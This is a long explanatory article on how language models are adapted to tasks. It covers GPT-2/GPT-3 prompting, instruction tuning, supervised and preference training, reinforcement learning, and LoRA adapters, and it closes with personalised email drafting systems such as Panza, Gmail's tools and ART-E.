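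GPT-2 summarized and translated poorly, but its results are hard to explain unless it had learned something about both tasks during pre-training. When OpenAI put "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model's summaries averaged 21.40 on ROUGE, against 15.03 without the prompt. Three random sentences from the article scored 20.98. GPT-2 also translated French into English with a BLEU score of 11.5, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without translated pairs. But OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

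Other researchers later tested the explanation by removing the demonstrations. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that translation scores fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU when the training text had no documents in two languages. Putting back only the documents with a text and its translation raised the score to 20.2, compared with 12.4 for documents that merely switch between languages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), a study of Google's PaLM model, examples with translations made up 0.5% of the training data but had a large effect on a model with 1 billion parameters and a smaller effect on one with 8 billion. Timing also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received its translated text at the start of pre-training lost the ability to translate after that text ran out.

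### GPT-3: a few examples in place of training

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. It averaged 71.8, while BERT, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0. A developer could now match a specialist model from two years earlier without training anything, although the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

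Adding one example to the instruction raised GPT-3's French-to-English translation score from 21.2 to 33.7 BLEU, and 64 examples raised it to 39.2. One sentence pair cannot teach a model French, so the example must mainly have helped GPT-3 use an ability it already had. Brown and colleagues left open how much a model learns new tasks from its prompt and how much it recognises tasks from its training.

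GPT-3's results were very uneven. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 39.5 translating from Romanian to English but 21.0 in the other direction, which is less surprising given that 93% of its training words were English.

Fine-tuning remained useful even after models could be prompted to do new tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 27 writing tasks. On German news summaries, the largest PaLM model scored 21.3 with one example in the prompt and 41.4 with fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller for turning facts into English sentences, where it scored 54.7 and 58.0. Some of the difference is probably style, because these scores measure how closely a text resembles the reference texts, and fine-tuning teaches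 a model to write like them.

### Instruction tuning: fine-tuning for generality

Fine-tuning had so far turned a general model into a specialist. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used it to make a model more general. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on 62 existing datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates, most of which asked for the same task in different ways. They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

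To check that FLAN had learned more than the 62 datasets it was fine-tuned on, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and fine-tuned the model without the whole group they were about to test. Before the translation test, for example, they fine-tuned it without any translation data. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Its scores on new types of task generally rose as the researchers added more groups to the fine-tuning.

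When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions (just "The dog runs." and "Le chien court."), the model did much worse on new tasks. The fine-tuning used roughly 250 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the pre-training text, so it probably added little knowledge. More likely, it taught the model to follow instructions. FLAN's weak results fit this explanation. It improved on only three of seven tests that mostly involved finishing a sentence, which is close to what pre-training already teaches.

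Instruction tuning initially made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Developers now routinely instruction-tune models of this size.

### What single-task systems did better

STOP's developers could trace an unhelpful letter to a rule and change that rule. T5 turns facts into a sentence without a written plan, so if it gets a date wrong, a developer has no rule to correct. The error comes from the model's parameters, and the version that Kale and Rastogi compared with DualEnc has 770 million of them.

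The new models were also much larger. GPT-3 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the smaller version of BERT. Google had kept even Transformers of ordinary size out of Smart Compose because they were too slow. The extra size may not help with a single narrow task. In the comparison by Maynez and colleagues, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.0 on turning facts into English, the same as fine-tuned PaLM with 540 billion.

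Failures became harder to predict when general models replaced single-task systems. Raffel and colleagues point out that T5 could answer "hamburger" when the only valid labels are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". They never saw this happen, but nothing in the design prevents it. Smart Reply, by contrast, could only suggest sentences from an approved list. Wrong answers also became harder to spot. GPT-2 named California as the largest US state by land area and gave that answer a probability of 59%. T5's mistakes are more likely to be in good English than those of DualEnc, whose grammar often broke down along with its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, so readers had some warning.

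### Where rules remain

These failures are the reason to keep using rules for high-stakes text. Raters found 8% of T5's texts inaccurate even when the subjects were familiar. That error rate may be tolerable in draft descriptions of singers, but not in summaries of a sick baby's condition overnight. A rule that copies a dose from the patient's record can also be wrong, but testing can find the error, and correcting the rule once removes it.

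Hybrid systems are designed to keep that control while still producing fluent text. In a test where systems wrote replies for a booking service, T5 left out a required detail, such as a time, in about 1% of replies. Another system, based on GPT-2, did so in 0.53%. Kale and Rastogi attribute the lower rate to the system's practice of writing five drafts and ranking them by how many required details were missing.

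For the clinic, a rule could pick the approved missed-dose sentence for the patient's medicine, and a language model could write the rest of the email. The program would then show the nurse only drafts that kept that sentence unchanged. Someone would still have to write and maintain an entry for each medicine, and the check can't catch a false reassurance elsewhere in the email.

Reiter also saw rules still in use in 2026 for text that has to be correct, though this is one expert's view of the field, not a count of systems.

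## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, usually many of them by a tiny amount each. Most of these parameters belong to weight matrices, tables of numbers that the network multiplies its inputs by. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. Even when the training could adjust every weight, none changed by as much as 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. Nobody can predict what a fine-tuned model will write by examining billions of such small changes.

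People can describe the procedure that produced the shifts. Four fine-tuning methods are common, and developers often apply several of them to the same model, one after another.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What training makes more probable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | The tokens of those answers | Writing or checking the answers |
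| Continued pre-training | A field's raw text | Every token of that text | Computation, often for billions of tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers with the better one marked | The better answer relative to the worse one | Comparing answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Requests and a way to score answers | Answers that score above average | Generating many answers and designing the score |

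### Training on answers and on raw text

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the same loss as pre-training, but counts only the tokens of the answer:

loss = −(log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁))

Here x is the request, such as the patient's email about her missed tablet, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the nurse's reply.

Training gives each token of the reply equal weight. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that nothing in such an example marks which parts matter for the task. If a nurse called Jo wrote most of the clinic's old replies, training would make "Kind regards, Jo" more probable in the same way as "Which medicine do you take?"

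In continued pre-training, the loss includes every token of a field's raw text, and developers usually need far more text than for fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They also fine-tuned the same model on 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, making several passes through the data.

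On a test of writing short programs, the model solved 49.7% of the problems after training on questions and answers, and 26.3% after training on a larger dataset of raw code. The test problems look much more like the questions and answers than like files of code. Continued pre-training on raw text is therefore mostly preparation for supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. A hospital that trained a model only on journal articles would get one that is good at continuing journal articles, but not necessarily at answering questions.

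### Training on preferences

Some qualities, such as a kind tone, are easier to recognise than to describe. In preference training, someone marks the better of two answers to the same request. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict these choices and then uses its predictions as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need the second model, which makes it faster and simpler, according to Windows Report's *Azure AI just made GPT-4.1 fine-tuning faster and more accessible*.

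DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. An answer's gain is its log-probability under the model in training, minus its log-probability under the frozen copy. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often about 0.1. Suppose the clinic prefers the draft "Which tablet do you take?" to "Take your next dose as usual." At the start both gains are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the better draft by 2 and lowers that of the worse draft by 3, the difference is 5. Multiplied by β, this is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

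The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the better draft changes relative to that of the worse one. The loss can fall even if both drafts become less probable, as long as the worse one drops further, so DPO does not guarantee that the model will write the better draft more often.

### Training on scores

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own responses rather than from answers supplied by the developer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a repeated cycle in which the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and the service updates the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward function can be a program that checks the response or another language model that grades it, for example using a written rubric that lists criteria and the points for each.

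Suppose the model writes four drafts for the patient with the missed tablet, and only one includes a question about which medicine she takes. Under the clinic's rule, that draft scores 1 and the others score 0. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average score, here 0.25, from each draft's score. The result is 0.75 for the draft with the question and -0.25 for each of the others. The update then makes every token in the draft with the question more probable and the tokens in the others less probable, in proportion to these differences.

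If all four drafts had scored 0, or all four had succeeded, the differences would all be 0 and the model would learn nothing from this email. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time.

The reward function also needs careful design, because one that only checked for a question mark would reward "How are you?" Training takes a lot of computation too, because the model has to write every answer that the reward function scores. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the model wrote about 320,000 answers, 32 for each of about 10,000 mathematics problems.

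### LoRA: training a small addition

All four methods can adjust every parameter, which people call full fine-tuning. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, so developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

and keeps W frozen. Training changes only the two smaller matrices, B and A, which together form an adapter. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, which the developer chooses.

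If a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns.

| | Trained values |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 |

LoRA trains 0.78% as many values as W contains. The product BA is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, so LoRA can change every entry of W. It cannot change them independently, because every row of BA is a mixture of the 16 rows of A. B usually starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant that sets the strength of the change.

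LoRA saves memory by reducing what training has to store besides the model. For each value it adjusts, the training program usually keeps a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change, and two running averages based on past gradients. It often stores these at higher precision than the model's weights. With LoRA, it needs them only for A and B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters at more than 560 GB for full fine-tuning and 145 GB for LoRA at rank 16. At two bytes per parameter, the frozen model takes up 140 of those 145 GB.

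LoRA reduces computation by less. For each token, full fine-tuning multiplies by every weight matrix once to run the model and once to pass the error back to earlier layers, then does a calculation of the same size to find the change to the matrix. LoRA skips only that last calculation, so it needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). For the matrix above, that is about 33.9 million multiplications per token instead of 50.3 million.

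LoRA also lets many customers share one stored model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes 80 MB and the model 14 GB. A hundred clinics sharing the model, each with its own adapter, would need about 22 GB, whereas a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 1,400 GB. The server runs the frozen matrices on all the clinics' emails together and adds the output of each clinic's own BA to that clinic's results.

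### When LoRA falls short

LoRA's inventors expected it to work because the changes a task requires might be simple enough to represent with a low rank. Biderman and colleagues tested this by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, trying many learning rates for each. The table gives the best scores for both methods, with LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

| Training text | Test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
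|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code (up to 20 billion tokens) | Writing short programs | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw web pages on mathematics (up to 20 billion) | School mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers (73 million) | Writing short programs | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers (103 million) | School mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in continued pre-training. It kept up in supervised fine-tuning, but only at a high rank. At the more usual rank of 16, the model solved only 35.8% of the programming problems after four passes through the questions and answers. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes made by full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those typically used for LoRA. LoRA therefore makes a simpler change to the model than full fine-tuning does, though that change is often good enough.

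Thinking Machines Lab was more optimistic about LoRA. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning datasets, using LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters lowered the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning, while lower-rank adapters matched it at first and then learned more slowly.

The results also depended on which matrices had adapters. A Transformer has attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention layers. Thinking Machines Lab found that this did worse than adapting only the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trained values.

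The company had a commercial interest in this result, since it announced a LoRA training service called Tinker in the same week (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). But it agrees with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA does worse when the dataset is too large for the adapter.

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can store by training it to memorise random tokens, which knowledge of language does not help predict. On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits per value, the adapter above, with its 40 million values, would hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token.

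Together these two figures roughly fit the results for Llama-2-7B. The 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers would nearly fill a rank-16 adapter. A rank-256 adapter is 16 times larger, but 20 billion tokens of code would fill it more than 15 times over. This arithmetic is crude, because a model can learn useful patterns from text without memorising it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the right rank in advance.

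Raising the rank does not always help. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that adapters, especially high-rank ones, often use far less of their rank than they could. When a penalty was added to the loss to spread the change more widely, predictions of Wikipedia-style text improved at every rank from 16 up.

LoRA is also sensitive to the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a test on classifying prompts by safety, with 15 training runs for each method. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. But the researchers had fixed the learning rates beforehand, and both turned out to be four times too high. On validation data, this lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the learning rate may explain much of the gap. The best rate for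 LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, the same ratio that Thinking Machines Lab found. Someone who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning will probably conclude that LoRA works badly.

In return, LoRA usually does less damage to a model's other abilities, though *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found exceptions at high learning rates.

### Does fine-tuning teach a model anything new?

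One influential view is that fine-tuning changes little inside a model. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes this statement and fairly criticizes the hypothesis's supporters for never defining "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

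Some fine-tuning needs little data. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which about 1,000 examples were enough to make a pre-trained model answer the way users want. It also cites work in which fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of tokens related to style.

Morris and colleagues devised a version of LoRA that keeps almost everything fixed, so that training can adjust as little as a single number. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

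| Trained values | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, improved the model's mathematics about two thirds as much as full fine-tuning did. Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

The exact gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues took the scores in the first and last rows from earlier work, and they give the untrained model's score on one of the six tests as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. They also note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which would make Qwen models unusually easy to improve. Llama models needed more trained values on the same kind of problem.

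Fine-tuning can add facts to a model. Tan and colleagues mixed invented secrets into the training data for a small Qwen model. For example, the answer to "What is the code of user80400?" was "49". The codes were random, so the model could not have learned them in pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit numbers.

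The amount of information the adapter stored depended on repetition. An eight-digit number contains 26.4 bits of information, and each training run went through the data three times.

| Copies of each eight-digit number in the data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore false in its strongest form. It still describes much ordinary instruction tuning well, because most of that training does not try to teach facts. Its critics add that performance on many tasks keeps improving long into fine-tuning, which would be odd if the training only had to select a format.

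### Why style needs few examples and facts need many

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model on 1,000 old replies. Nearly all of them greet the patient by name, use short sentences and end with the clinic's telephone number, so the examples push the parameters in much the same direction. The model could already write such emails before fine-tuning, so the training only has to make this style more probable than others.

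Learning the missed-dose rule for one medicine does little to help the model learn the rule for another, so the thousand replies do not reinforce one another in the same way. If only one reply concerns a particular medicine, the model may store only about a sixth of the information in that rule, as happened with the eight-digit numbers that appeared once. It would then reply in the clinic's style but perhaps give the wrong number of hours.

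The main obstacle to storing facts in an adapter is that training has to repeat each fact, preferably many times. A thousand eight-digit numbers contain only 26,400 bits, and a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million. For larger collections, space matters as well. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that higher-rank adapters store more facts but that every adapter has a limit, and it suggests dividing the facts among several small ones.

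Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it invent more answers, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. For the clinic, retrieving the leaflet is cheaper and safer than fine-tuning the model on it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model memorized none of the secrets through reinforcement learning. It made 1,536 attempts at one two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data. For codes repeated this often, at most 10 attempts were right. The model never produced a correct eight-digit number, so it was never rewarded for one. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it shows the model the answer.

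A reward of 0 or 1 also provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer it scores, while an example answer provides some information with every token. Thinking Machines Lab uses this limit to explain why rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in its reinforcement learning experiments. The 320,000 scored answers provided at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million trained values in which to store them.

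That limit applies to answers the model rarely writes. On three-digit addition, the model was right 77% of the time before training, so it often earned a reward during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both raised accuracy to about 95%. Tan and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and supervised fine-tuning about 193.

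To test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, researchers let the original model try each problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, though its success rate on a single try was 23.5%. Much of the benefit of short training came from better-formatted answers, and longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

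Recall of facts shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models given up to 64 tries answered general-knowledge questions better after reinforcement learning than before it. As the number of tries approached 256, the original models nearly caught up. They evidently had many of the facts but gave them too low a probability to produce them reliably.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical argument for this view. If a model never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to reward, so it makes no progress. The paper also reports that training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, does extend the range of problems a model can solve, which makes sense because those answers come from outside the model.

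There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that look up information with tools over several steps. The trained model's advantage over the original grew with the number of tries. Most of the improvement came from using the retrieved information better, with little change in what the model searched for. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher helped with a small number of problems that the model always failed. Once the model sometimes succeeded, training could continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat one trained with reinforcement learning alone more consistently when models had 256 tries.

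This dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in a strict sense it could already write any solution. It is reasonable to call a solution that turns up once in 64 tries an existing ability, but one that would turn up once in a billion is too rare to be useful, and a method that makes it routine has taught the model something by any practical standard. Reinforcement learning usually makes existing abilities more reliable, and it seems able to teach new ones when the model can reach them through steps it sometimes takes.

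The clinic could reasonably use reinforcement learning to make the model ask which medicine a patient takes, because the model already asks sometimes. This wouldn't work for teaching the model the clinic's new telephone number, which it is very unlikely to produce by chance.

### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Customers can rarely fine-tune the newest and strongest models, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

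Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models separately. In February 2026, it said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training these two models on its platform, Foundry. In May, it released reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning as generally available for several Gemini 3 models from 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20 November. All are from the faster, cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. The announcements of the newer Gemini 4 models don't mention fine-tuning. Google also offers preference tuning and has previewed reinforcement learning for two of the Flash models. Running a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as running the original, according to Google Cloud.

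Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a wider mix of models. In July 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Its *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In March, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced that SageMaker, another AWS service, had added supervised, preference and reinforcement training for 12 more open-weight models. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces Customization for Amazon Nova Models with Ready-to-Use SageMaker Recipes* reports that customers can also do continued pre-training on some Nova models.

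Retirement dates matter because an adapter is useless without its base model. Training fits B and A to one particular W, and a newer model has different weights and often different matrix sizes. A clinic that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI would have to start again in January with another model, and would need its original training emails. With an open-weight model, it could store the frozen weights itself and use the adapter for as long as it liked.

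## How is a general model made to write one person's email?

Developers have two main ways to make a general model write email like a particular person. They can fine-tune the model on emails the person has sent, or have the software add some of those emails to the prompt each time it drafts a new one. In tests of Panza, a research system that combines the two, fine-tuning mattered far more for style. Gmail's writing tools also draw on the user's old messages, but Google doesn't say whether it trains anything for each user.

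The facts in an email also have to be right. If Jo, the clinic's nurse, wants to tell her colleagues that a meeting has moved, the model has to get the new day from her prompt or another document.

### Panza: turning old emails into training examples

*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that people can train and run on their own computers, so they don't have to upload their mailboxes to a company.

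Supervised fine-tuning needs requests paired with good answers, but a folder of sent mail contains only the answers. Panza fills in the requests with a method called reverse instructions, in which a language model reads each sent email and writes an instruction that might have produced it. For example, a user called David emailed Cheryl to say that a proposal looked good and that they could discuss it the next day. From this, Meta's Llama 3 8B produced the instruction "Write an email to Cheryl, stating that the proposal looks good", followed by a request to suggest a more detailed discussion.

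Panza then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, teaching it to answer each instruction with David's real email. Only the instructions are machine-written, so the model learns to write from David's own sentences.

When David types a new instruction, the program also searches his old emails. A small model converts the instruction and each email into separate lists of numbers. The program then picks the emails whose lists are most similar to the instruction's and adds them to the prompt.

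The researchers tested Panza on nine mailboxes with between 150 and 742 emails each. Four belonged to employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails a US regulator made public, and volunteers donated the other five. The researchers trained on 80% of each mailbox and tested on the rest. Training usually took less than an hour.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

The researchers measured wording with BLEU and ROUGE, which compare each draft with the email the user actually wrote. They measured style with MAUVE, which treats a collection of drafts and a collection of real emails as probability distributions and estimates how much they differ. A MAUVE score near 1 means the collections are statistically very similar. People generally found a model's drafts plausible if the model averaged more than 20 out of 100 on BLEU and more than 0.75 on MAUVE.

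When models trained on different people's mail followed the same person's instructions, their BLEU scores were about the same, but MAUVE was between 0.6 and 1.0 for the model trained on that person's mail and close to 0 for the others. BLEU therefore mostly reflects whether a draft carries out the instruction, while MAUVE reflects whose style it is in.

Every fine-tuned version did much better than the original Llama 3 given old emails in its prompt. Full fine-tuning and RoSA, a variant of LoRA that also changes a small number of individual weights, did about equally well. Ordinary LoRA did somewhat worse, especially on style.

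The researchers also tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two users by putting all of each user's training emails in its prompt. Its BLEU scores were lower than Panza's, and its MAUVE scores were near 0. A MAUVE score near 0 is not as bad as it sounds, because a model fine-tuned on the wrong person's emails also scores near 0. The test sets were small, with only 30 emails for the smallest mailbox. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and newer models may be better at copying a style from examples.

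Retrieval sometimes made the fine-tuned models worse. Adding old emails to the prompt lowered the average BLEU score, probably because the models copied too much from them. The drafts still sounded like the user but followed the new instruction less closely. The researchers fixed this by also including retrieved emails in the training prompts, so the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

Users also preferred the fine-tuned models. Six people trained Panza on their own mail and rated drafts from 1 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). Llama 3 with retrieval averaged 2.10, full fine-tuning 2.56 and RoSA 2.65.

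Fine-tuning seems to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. On six standard tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, the fine-tuned models kept more than 98% of the original model's performance, although the researchers tested only the models trained for David.

### How many emails are enough?

Fewer than 100 emails can be enough to train a general model to write one person's email. Across seven users, models trained on 25 emails reached about 90% of the BLEU score and 85% of the MAUVE score of models trained on all the training emails. With 75 to 100 emails, BLEU was about as high as with the full set, but matching the full-set MAUVE score took more emails.

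Fine-tuning a model to write in a literary style takes more text. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LoRA adapters on the books of ten authors, including Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse, then used a separate program to predict which author each output imitated.

| Method | Outputs matched to the right author |
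|---|---|
| Five excerpts in the prompt | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 tokens | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on 28,000 tokens | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on 80,000 tokens | 88% |

With ten authors, guessing would achieve about 11%. Panza's drafts average about 100 tokens, so 75 emails may contain only about 7,500 tokens. Part of the explanation is probably that much of a person's email style consists of greetings, sign-offs and length, which stay the same from message to message. Panza also started from a model that could already write emails, and made up to 11 passes through its small training sets, compared with three for the novelists.

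### Does the model also answer like the person?

A model that fits someone's text may not answer as they would. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used people's Google search histories to collect the web pages they had visited. They trained a separate adapter for each of 150 people on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Each adapter lowered the model's loss on pages from the same person that were not in the training data, by 0.38 per token on average. The same adapter also lowered the loss on other people's pages by about 0.27, so most of the gain was not personal. The remaining 0.11 came from something specific to the person that the parameters had stored.

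The researchers then gave the model 36 general-knowledge questions that the participants had also answered. The model's preferred answer matched the person's own answer 33.7% of the time without the adapter and 32.9% with it, compared with 25% by chance. The adapter made correct answers more probable, but it made the person's own wrong answers less probable. Retrieving passages from the person's pages added almost nothing.

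The result may not apply to email, because the model was very small and the data were pages people had visited rather than emails they had written. Still, it's a reason to be careful with a draft that contains a decision. A model could learn exactly how Jo turns down an invitation without getting any better at predicting which ones she would turn down.

### What Google says about Gmail

Gmail can draft emails without users having to train a model. "Help me write" drafts an email from a short prompt, and Suggested Replies offers answers to incoming messages. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, from January 2026, describes Suggested Replies as an update to Smart Reply that matches how the user writes. In its example, an aunt asks whether to bring cake instead of pie, and Gmail drafts an answer for the user to edit and approve.

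Google added personal context to "Help me write" over the following months. Barnes (2026), in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, gives the example of a request for a quick status email about a project. Gmail searches the user's emails, chats and Google Drive files for details, then writes a draft that includes dates and budgets. *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (Google, May 2026) lists this search separately from a second feature, which matches the tone and style of the user's earlier emails.

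Only some users get the personalised version. In November, Google (2026) extended only the non-personalised version of "Help me write" to all adult users of Workspace, its service for organisations, and turned it on by default.

According to Google's help page, the personalised tool automatically takes details such as flight times and hotel booking codes from the user's other emails and files. A "Sources" button shows which emails and files it used. Google says it uses this information only to improve the user's drafts in "Help me write", and warns that the tool may suggest inaccurate information.

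The Sources button strongly suggests that Gmail retrieves facts and puts them in the prompt. How it matches the user's style is less clear. Gmail could add old emails to the prompt, keep a written summary of the style, or train a small adapter for each person. Google has trained for each user before, in Smart Compose. It credits Gemini 3 with many of the January improvements but doesn't say whether it fine-tuned the model for email or how often the drafts contain mistakes.

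### ART-E: a small model trained to search email

Developers can train a model directly to find the right facts in a mailbox. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025), a conference talk, describes ART-E, which can search a mailbox and open emails to answer questions such as "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" OpenPipe built ART-E by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning.

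The training needed realistic mailboxes and questions with known answers. OpenPipe used about 500,000 Enron emails. It gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in batches of 20 and asked for questions a user might ask that those emails answered. OpenPipe then filtered out the unrealistic questions, which left a few thousand. During training, another language model compared each of ART-E's answers with the known answer.

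According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the model was trained with GRPO and made four attempts at each question. A correct answer scored highest, with a small bonus for fewer mailbox searches. Saying it could not find the answer scored much higher than giving a wrong one. So even when all four attempts failed, training could still make "I don't know" more likely than an invented date.

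| Model | Correct answers | Cost of 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| ART-E before training | about 40% | |
| ART-E after training | 96% | roughly a tenth of o4-mini's |
| OpenAI's o3 | 90% | $55 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | below 90% | $8 |

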